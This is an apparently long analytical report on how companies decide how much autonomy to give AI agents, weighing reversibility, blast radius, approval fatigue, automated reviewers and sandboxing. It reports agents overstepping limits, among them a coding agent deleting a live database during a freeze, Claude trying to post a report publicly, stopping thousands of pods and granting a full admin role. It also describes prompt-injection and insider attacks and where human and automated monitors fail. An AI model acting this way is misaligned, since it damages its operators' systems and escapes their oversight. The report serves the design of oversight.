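| Feng and colleagues | Level 1: user as operator | Level 5: user as observer | The developer chooses, and an outside body certifies the maximum | No, but the proposed evaluation partly measures ability |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1: hands on | A5: mind off | The company assesses risk, up to a cap | Partly: capability sets the cap |
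| Tuan and Sanyal | L0: suggest | L3: delegate | The company sets a level, and the agent must pass tests for it | Partly: the tests also cover propensity |
| Shajari | Recommendations only | Independent action below the ceiling | The principal sets the ceiling, and policy and current evidence do the rest | No, but test results can count as evidence |
| Codex | Read-only, with approval for other actions | Full access, no approvals | The user or administrator chooses | No |
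| Claude Code | Manual mode | Bypass mode | The user or administrator chooses | Only in auto mode, by model version |

A single scale from direct control to responsible autonomy hides some differences between agents. Codex in read-only mode with no approval prompts is near direct control in its permissions but near responsible autonomy in its independence. Shajari allows for changes that neither increase nor decrease an agent's latitude overall, such as raising its spending limit while closing its access to customer records. Friedman had the same difficulty placing British car firms, which tightened control over tasks while offering their workers better career prospects.

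None of the schemes automatically gives an agent more latitude when its ability improves. Tuan and Sanyal's scheme comes closest, because an agent has to do better in tests to qualify for a higher level, but the company still decides which level to test it for. Under the ExxonMobil scheme, a higher capability rating only raises the cap, and both example systems are one level below their caps.

Anthropic's restriction on auto mode looks more like a capability tier, though a model's ability does not fully explain it. Through Anthropic's own service, auto mode requires Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, a later version of either, or a Fable model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, it requires at least Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 or a Fable model, so the same model, Opus 4.6, qualifies on one service but not the other. Anthropic also lists no model requirement for bypass mode, so a user can give an older model more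 latitude than auto mode would.

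## Which tasks merit latitude

Codex seems to recommend a mode based on how easily a programmer could undo its mistakes, and a company can apply the same test to each step of a job. When the billing agent corrects the tax error, a mistake in its private copy of the code does far less damage than one in the customer database. A single level of latitude for the whole job will be too strict for some steps or too loose for others.

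In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort the actions of financial agents into twelve classes, which range from reading records, through contacting customers and moving money, to changing access rights and creating further agents. They argue that, judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. They add that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably riskier, so the type of action is only a starting point for assessing risk.

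### Whether anyone can undo the action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade actions by how far someone can reverse them, and suggest a policy for each class:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step can make up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
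| R3 | Recovery needs other people or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state from its own account without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A public message fails the last condition because its readers will still know what it said after it is deleted.

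A shared file is a harder case, because an edit that is easy to undo at first may become hard to undo once someone else changes the file. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A merging procedure removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

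People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register places 62 per cent of its 536 tools in R0 and 21 per cent in R4. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. The sample over-represented tools in the middle of the scale, so agreement across the whole register may be higher.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives actions weights for irreversibility, from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion, with 0.1 for changing a version-controlled file and 0.8 for sending an email. It lets companies adjust these weights if they have backups or approval workflows. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) instead treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. The second view seems better, because a manager's approval may make a wrong deletion less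 likely but doesn't make it easier to reverse.

### How large the loss could be

A reversible action can still do serious harm. A billing company might withdraw a faulty software release within an hour, but by then every customer may have received a wrong invoice.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars the agent can reach. A company can shrink the blast radius without knowing how reliable the agent is, for example by giving it access to one customer's invoices instead of everyone's. Unused permissions still add to the blast radius, because an attacker may exploit them.

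### How easily someone can check the result

A programmer can often check a code change by running automated tests. But if an agent misunderstands a tax rule and writes both the code that applies it and the tests for that code, both will contain the same mistake and the tests will pass.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the share of the agent's own faults that a checker misses by the share it misses of faults planted by someone else. If a checker misses 30 per cent of the agent's faults and 10 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, so the checker is much less reliable on this agent's work than its general record suggests. A ratio of 1 means that the agent and the checker fail independently. Ghanem would allow more autonomy where an independent check exists, preferably a deterministic tool or a formal proof, though these can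 test only what someone thought to specify.

### How clear the instruction is

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber security agencies wrote, describes an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch "and while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which investigators might have needed, because its account has permission to delete them. An honest employee could have made the same request and meant that the agent should compress the old files.

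*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing a requirement and can either search for it or ask a busy person. If asking costs little, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. Another search is worthwhile as long as it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the combined cost of the answer and the remaining wait, which a successful search would avoid. For example, if an answer costs £1, the remaining wait costs £2 and a search costs 10p, the agent should keep searching until the chance of success falls below one in thirty. This helps only if the agent notices that a requirement is missing, which it won't if it assumes that "clean up" means "delete".

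### Whether outsiders can write what the agent reads

Language models receive instructions and information in the same form, as text, so an agent may follow an instruction that an outsider has hidden in an email or a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world.

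An agent that answers customers' emails can read strangers' messages, look up customers' accounts and send replies. The company can remove the third ability by having an employee send the replies. It could instead remove the second by having the agent answer only general questions, with no access to accounts.

Even reading can leak information, because an agent that fetches a web page can put private data into the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested how much this matters on recorded agent runs, including 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval before every write would have paused 18 of the 29. Their own guard also requires approval before the agent contacts an unlisted destination once it has read data, and it would have paused all 29. In 1,209 runs without attacks, it would have raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. The recordings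 all come from one older model, and they can't show whether a person would have refused the requests.

### What delay costs

If an intruder is copying files from a company's server, an agent that waits twenty minutes for approval may act too late. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person authorise a class of urgent actions in advance, within set limits, and audit a sample of them afterwards. For example, the agent might block a suspicious address, with the block expiring automatically after an hour.

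Disconnecting a production server is a harder example because it may stop the intruder but also interrupts service to customers. Ghanem would let the agent do it alone only if the company has tested automatic restoration, and would otherwise require approval. The agent may not take actions outside the agreed limits, even when they cannot wait. This is strict, but attackers often invent emergencies, and they could get in easily if a company relaxed its limits whenever a message sounded urgent.

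### A rule for deciding when to check

These features affect four quantities:

- p is the probability that an action is harmful. Unclear instructions and exposure to outsiders raise it.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, including the cost of undoing what someone can undo.
- d is the share of harmful actions that a check catches.
- c is the cost of the check, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

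Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays c and still suffers the harmful actions that the check misses, so its expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. The check is worthwhile if this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

c < p × d × L

The company should therefore require a check when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the chance of a harmful action, times the share of such actions the check catches, times the loss from such an action.

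The rule applies only to actions the agent is permitted to take, because otherwise a large enough expected benefit could justify almost any action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares acting, asking and staying silent in a similar way, but first excludes any external action without known authorisation.

### One agent, four tasks

Suppose the billing company uses one agent for four tasks. All the figures here are illustrative:

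| Task | Chance of harm (p) | Share caught (d) | Loss (L) | Value of check (p × d × L) | Cost of check (c) | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply | 5% | 90% | £2 | £0.09 | £1 | No |
| Refactoring code under test | 2% | 60% | £200 | £2.40 | £20 | No |
| Issuing a refund | 3% | 80% | £80 | £1.92 | £1.50 | Yes |
| Deleting production data | 0.5% | 70% | £500,000 | £1,750 | £100 | Yes |

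A bad draft does little harm because an employee will read it before sending it anyway. If the same agent, with the same writing ability, sent its own replies and a bad one cost £50 in lost goodwill, a check would be worth £2.25 and the company should require it.

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The agent makes more harmful changes when refactoring than when deleting data, but the tests catch most of them before they count towards the 2 per cent, and a programmer can restore the old version.

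With the same probabilities, checking a refund saves more than it costs on average only when the possible loss exceeds £62.50 (£1.50 ÷ (0.03 × 0.8)). The company could let the agent issue smaller refunds alone and send larger ones to an employee.

The choice can also change abruptly. If the chance of a wrong refund fell from 3 to 2 per cent, a check on an £80 refund would be worth only £1.28, and the company should stop checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds such jumps in a more general model, where a slight change in a worker's or an AI system's ability can switch the best policy from checked to unchecked delegation. But near the threshold, a wrong choice costs only pennies per refund, so the company needn't estimate p very precisely.

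For deletions, the check is clearly worthwhile, but it misses 30 per cent of the harmful ones, so the company still expects to lose £750 per deletion. It would do better to make deletions reversible. If deleted data stayed recoverable for 30 days and a mistake cost £2,000 to repair, a check would be worth only £7, and the agent could work alone until the final erasure, which would need approval.

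Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze. The company running the platform recovered the data from a snapshot, then separated development data from production data and improved its ability to reverse changes. These safeguards did not depend on the agent following instructions.

### Unknown probabilities and chosen moments

The rule requires an estimate of p, which a company can hardly get for rare, serious actions. In the example, checking deletions stops being worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 3,500 is harmful. Even if one in 100 were harmful, the company would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harmful deletions in 300. To rule out a rate of one in 3,500 with the same confidence, it would need about 10,500 deletions without a harmful one. Few companies delete production data that often, so a clean record is weak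 evidence for removing the check.

Adversaries make past frequencies even less useful. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that attackers work to invalidate historical estimates, and that capable ones also suppress logs and try to do damage faster than it can be repaired. An agent may handle 10,000 emails safely and then receive one whose wording redirects it. The sender can choose a holiday weekend and send the same message to every copy of the agent, so p jumps close to 1 just when L is highest and nobody is there to check.

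The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example from procurement. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. No estimate based on the agent's ordinary errors would have included this attack, but narrower access would have limited the loss.

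### Many small actions

The rule also treats each action separately, so a customer who learns that refunds under £62.50 go through unchecked can ask for five of £60. Separately approved actions can also add up to too much without any dishonesty. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that will tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. When a supplier's prices jump, it makes sense for every agent to buy immediately. Each order passed its own check, but together they exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Orders from ten agents stayed within the limit, while those from a thousand reached 48 times the limit.

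Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget. Before an order goes through, the system deducts from the budget a cautious estimate of the money the company could not recover, which in the simulation is 52 per cent of the price. A $40,000 order uses up $20,800, so the budget covers twelve such orders and the system refuses the thirteenth. An attacker gains little by splitting orders, because the deduction depends on their total value. Stopping all the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well, because the money had already gone by then.

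With the budget in place, the company never exceeded its limit, but only 14 per cent of the purchases during the rush went through, and some of those that didn't may have been good ones. The budget can also fail if the charges are wrong or if one event causes many losses that the company had assumed were independent.

A low average rate of harmful steps can also hide serious harm within a single long task. If an agent takes 200 steps and leaks a customer file in one of them, only 0.5 per cent of its steps were harmful, but the file has still been exposed. *G-CARB* (2026) reports experiments in which a method kept the rate of harmful steps within its budget while the average loss over whole tasks exceeded that budget.

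### Official guidance on privileges

In guidance published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend requiring human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

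They recommend more than limiting each agent to the minimum privileges. High-impact actions should require credentials that the system issues only when the agent needs them. The system should check authorisation at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when it must ask for approval.

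*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that follows this last recommendation only in part. Its developers label actions as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user.

The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is stricter than the expected-loss rule, which would allow a risky task if it were valuable enough and had a good check. They argue that methods for securing and evaluating agents are immature, and that organisations should meanwhile assume agents may behave unexpectedly. The restriction is reasonable where p is unknown and L is very large, but it seems too cautious for refunds, where a company can count its mistakes and cap its losses.

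*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is somewhat more permissive. It also ties oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, but would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

A company may make these decisions carefully and still not write them down. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, August 2026) cites a survey in which 41 per cent of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, and 39 per cent used it informally with no policy. The guide proposes a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse.

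In a summary for the training company SANS, Zeltser divides actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each its own autonomy level. At the manual level a person does everything, and at the advisory level the agent only recommends. A supervised agent needs approval for each action. A conditional agent acts within set limits and leaves exceptions to a person, while an independent agent acts alone and a person audits its actions later. Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the largest, because the agent can then act without approval each time.

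The main example is an agent that removes fraudulent emails from employees' mailboxes. It may read every mailbox on its own, but a person approves each permanent deletion. If the agent quarantines messages instead, an administrator can restore any it removed wrongly, so the agent can handle routine removals on its own.

Zeltser's guide deals with security work, but the same columns can serve other departments. A row for the refund agent might contain the following (the entries are invented):

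| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Customer refunds |
| Autonomy | Read account history: independent. Refund up to £60: conditional. Larger refund: supervised |
| Accountable person | Head of customer support |
| Gate | An employee approves refunds above £60 and any second refund to the same customer within a month |
| Residual risk | Many small false claims, limited by a daily total of £1,500 |
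| Reevaluation trigger | Ten wrong refunds in a month, or a new model. Expires on 31 March |

The named person has a reason to look at the agent's record, and the agent's latitude ends on the expiry date unless somebody renews it. Hsu and colleagues include both in their profiles, which also lapse when the company gives the agent a more consequential type of action or removes a critical control.

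The matrix avoids false precision about p, but its five classes are broad. "Write" could cover both correcting a spelling mistake in a version-controlled file and giving a stranger administrator rights, so a company would need to divide it further. Zeltser notes that each row must also be enforced through permission settings or, where those fall short, manual checks. The guide does not yet include evidence that organisations using the matrix have fewer incidents.

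### Sorting steps instead of people

Friedman's managers mostly granted discretion by person and job, and found it slow and difficult to take back. The billing company, by contrast, can let its agent edit a private copy freely, require approval for the database change a minute later, and then let it work freely again.

The contrast is one of degree. Employers also allow more discretion in some parts of a job than in others, but they can hardly change those limits from one minute to the next.

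The reasons for granting latitude differ too. Friedman's central workers got it because they were hard to replace or dangerous to provoke, and neither factor is part of the expected-loss rule. The company could replace its agent within the hour, and a human worker that easy to replace would be peripheral. Yet it can sensibly let the agent refactor code alone because a bad change is easy to reverse.

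Setting latitude step by step is complicated because one step can change the risk of the next. A £40 refund may need no check if the agent has read only the company's own records, but may need one if it has just opened an email from a stranger.

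## How well human approval and technical limits constrain agents

The billing company can stop its agent from wrongly deleting customer records by having a programmer approve every deletion command or by giving the agent an account that cannot delete anything. Friedman would have called both direct control. But approval depends on the programmer recognising every bad command, while the restricted account blocks all deletions, including legitimate ones, even when nobody is supervising the agent.

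Supervision here means that a person watches, approves or corrects an agent's actions. Confinement means that technical limits, such as an isolated environment or narrow credentials, constrain the agent whether or not anyone is watching. A supervisor can judge a case nobody foresaw, such as a customer asking the company to erase her data, but confinement can only apply distinctions that someone has built into it. In the expected-loss rule, better supervision catches a larger share of harmful actions, and tighter confinement mainly limits the loss any of them can cause.

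People confuse human approval with technical limits partly because an approval prompt looks like a technical limit. The software reliably stops and waits, but whether the agent proceeds depends on the person who answers. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats them separately, listing least privilege among its design principles and human oversight among its operation principles.

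### Older findings on people who monitor machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty with supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research suggesting that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Operators who no longer do the work also lose the skill they need to take over. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

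In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, people's workload fell and routine performance improved. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

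The finding is a warning about approval prompts, because an agent that proposes a command and waits for approval has already chosen the action. It may not carry over fully, since an approver can spend ten minutes reading a command, while the pilot of a failing aircraft has to act quickly.

### How often people approve

In practice, few people seem to review permission prompts closely. Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

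The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether users review prompts carefully. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of them, almost the same share as someone who approves everything without reading. Anthropic also reports a more informative figure: users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they do push back when a question seems worth thinking about. Still, a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which tells us little about whether she would spot a dangerous command.

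Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. A company that asks its staff for too many approvals may therefore end up with less supervision than one that asks for a few. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, in which a second model checks the riskier actions, because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and were moving towards having no checks.

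### An experiment with planted commands

To measure what approvers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode's automated check on the same commands. Its published counts imply this breakdown:

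| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for the testers too. A company that uses a person to back up an automated check shouldn't assume that the person will catch what the check misses.

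Testers also did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain this, but long sessions may have differed in other ways. For example, testers who clicked through quickly may have seen more prompts. If fatigue is the cause, each additional prompt makes the others slightly less useful, and the expected-loss rule will overstate the value of a check if it uses a fixed share of harmful actions caught.

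But fatigue cannot explain why people missed about 83 per cent of the commands at the start. Some may not have understood what the commands would do, and others may not have expected danger in a paid coding exercise. Cutting the number of prompts might therefore help less than it would if fatigue were the only cause.

The testers also risked nothing, because they were not working on their own projects. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably read a command to delete it more carefully. Anthropic, which makes the automated check, used the results to justify turning it on by default, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment is good evidence about people who answer a stream of routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about a specialist who approves two database changes a week.

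### Automated reviewers

Auto mode's check falls between supervision and confinement. It works when nobody is watching, and in the experiment its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. But it judges actions one at a time instead of enforcing a fixed limit, so it can misjudge them.

Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than an employee wanted. It missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 per cent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

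In the cases it missed, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, it might treat a request for Claude to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who approves actions herself has an advantage here because she knows what she meant by the instruction.

Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the check so that the agent can't use them to argue for approval. The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This makes some cases harder to judge. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

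Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates above, the check would block 83 dangerous actions and miss 17, but it would also block about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A person who had to rule on every block would soon learn that most are mistakes. Claude Code instead tells the agent to look for a safer way to continue, and asks the user only after repeated blocks.

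Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. However, users chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. That would explain part of the difference.

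Outside tests give mixed evidence on how much protection an automated reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each of several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. In the same tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time when it had full access and 5.8 per cent with Codex's automatic review. Some of that drop may be due to Codex's sandbox, which full access also removes.

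### How supervision changes with experience

More experienced users of an agent approve fewer of its steps individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does after a user's instruction until it stops.

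Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience, from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be encouraging, because a person who watches the direction of the work may notice more than one who answers many small approval requests.

The figures fit less encouraging explanations too. A user who approves every step can redirect Claude at the next prompt and has less need to interrupt. People who didn't trust the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

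In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), or because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Users seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work, so the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how much harm people prevent.

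Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge says people can stay vigilant. Some of these users were no doubt doing something else.

People supervised difficult work less closely. In a separate sample from companies and developers who had built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each step. A Claude model estimated these figures from single tool calls, so they may not count people who reviewed the work later.

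An agent can also ask for supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But as with the request to clean up the firewall logs, asking does little to prevent mistakes when the agent is confident it is right.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

Many companies review an agent's finished work without supervising its individual steps. Programmers do this through pull requests, which let colleagues inspect proposed changes before they are added to the main code.

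In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

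The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests a month before the increase, 11 of which nobody reviewed. With 310 a month, the number without human review would be about 99, or nine times as many. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The remaining human review became more cursory. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while they continued to approve about half without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have dealt with the extra work by approving more pull requests without comment, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

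Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little. The company had an unusually generous supply of AI tools, so other firms may see a smaller increase in output and less pressure on reviewers.

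Google's engineers have met the same bottleneck. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that the slow part of shipping software has shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. The Decoder reports that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and that human developers review it.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure does not measure how closely anyone read those changes. An engineer who explains what she wants and accepts the result has steered the change, but she may have checked very little of it.

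### What confinement does better, and what it costs

An account without permission to delete blocks the ten-thousandth deletion request as reliably as the first. Technical limits still take human effort, but people can do most of the work beforehand. Someone works out what the task needs, sets the limits and tests whether they hold. She can do this without a queue of prompts waiting, and a colleague can check her work. Good limits also reduce the amount of supervision needed. If the agent works on copies in a sandbox, nobody needs to approve each edit.

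Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. Suppose the billing agent has a sandbox with the code and some sample invoices, but the tax error appears only when the software fetches live exchange rates. The agent cannot reproduce the error. A programmer can reproduce it for the agent, which takes time, or open a connection to the exchange-rate service, but the connection also lets data leave the sandbox unless the company restricts what the agent can send.

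The main drawback of such limits is that they keep the agent from finishing some of its work. The company can easily see the unfinished work, but not the accidents that the limits prevent. Employees who keep running into refusals will probably ask for wider access, and the person who grants it may find it simpler to allow everything than to work out which permissions were missing.

Confinement also doesn't make the agent's permitted work correct. An agent that can change only the billing code can still write the wrong tax rule, and tests or a reviewer have to catch that mistake.

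### When the task itself needs broad access

Three actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic show where fixed limits become difficult. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. If the task did not need public sites, a rule allowing connections only to internal addresses would have stopped this without any judgment about the report.

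In another case, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An agent that maintains such a system has to be able to stop processes. The company could let the agent stop only jobs it had started itself, but that would require the system to record who owned each job, and it would prevent the agent from clearing up after anyone else.

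In the remaining case, which is harder still, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An agent that sets up access for other people must be able to grant some roles. The company can limit which ones, and that would have prevented this mistake. But an agent that also sets up new administrators must be able to grant full administrative control, so it could still make the same mistake.

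A permission generally cannot block a harmful action without also blocking legitimate actions that use it in the same way. For example, refunds to customers and fraudsters go through the same payment system. The company can limit the size and number of refunds, but someone or something still has to decide which ones are legitimate. Tasks with broad access therefore depend most on supervision, but they often have too many steps for a person to follow.

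The company can at least save human attention for the steps that confinement handles badly. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles an engineer named Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks each review himself. This is one satisfied customer's habit, but it is sensible because he can repair his own code quietly, whereas a colleague may already have acted on a bad review by the time he notices the mistake.

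People can also review results afterwards. Markus Nispel, a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, argues for this in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. In his example, an agent repairs a network fault at night, and an employee reads the logs in the morning and assumes all is well. The logs don't show that the agent also made three other changes, broader than anyone intended, because its constraints didn't require it to flag them. Later review works only if the company has set limits beforehand and keeps records detailed enough to show when the agent exceeded them.

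### What organisations rely on

Many organisations lack such records. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, while 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, at least 21 per cent of respondents had dropped approvals without being able to trace everything their agents did.

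The answers depended a good deal on the question, and 84 per cent said yes when asked more loosely whether they had visibility into how AI systems use data and other systems. Three in four organisations reported an AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had one access data it should not have or start an action nobody had approved. These figures are self-reported, and a "warning sign" could be quite minor, so they do not measure how much damage agents caused.

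Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most common, along with outside containment and human oversight. Many respondents thus relied more on instructions, which an agent may not follow, than on an enforced list of permissions.

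Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, gave Zorz a plausible explanation. It is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it has an interest in persuading companies to set such limits.

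The delay makes restrictions harder to introduce, because employees come to depend on whatever the agent can reach. If a company starts with a short list of permissions instead, it learns from each refused request one specific thing the agent may need. Someone can then decide whether to add that permission without first working out which parts of a much broader grant the agent was using.

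## Whether greater capability justifies greater autonomy

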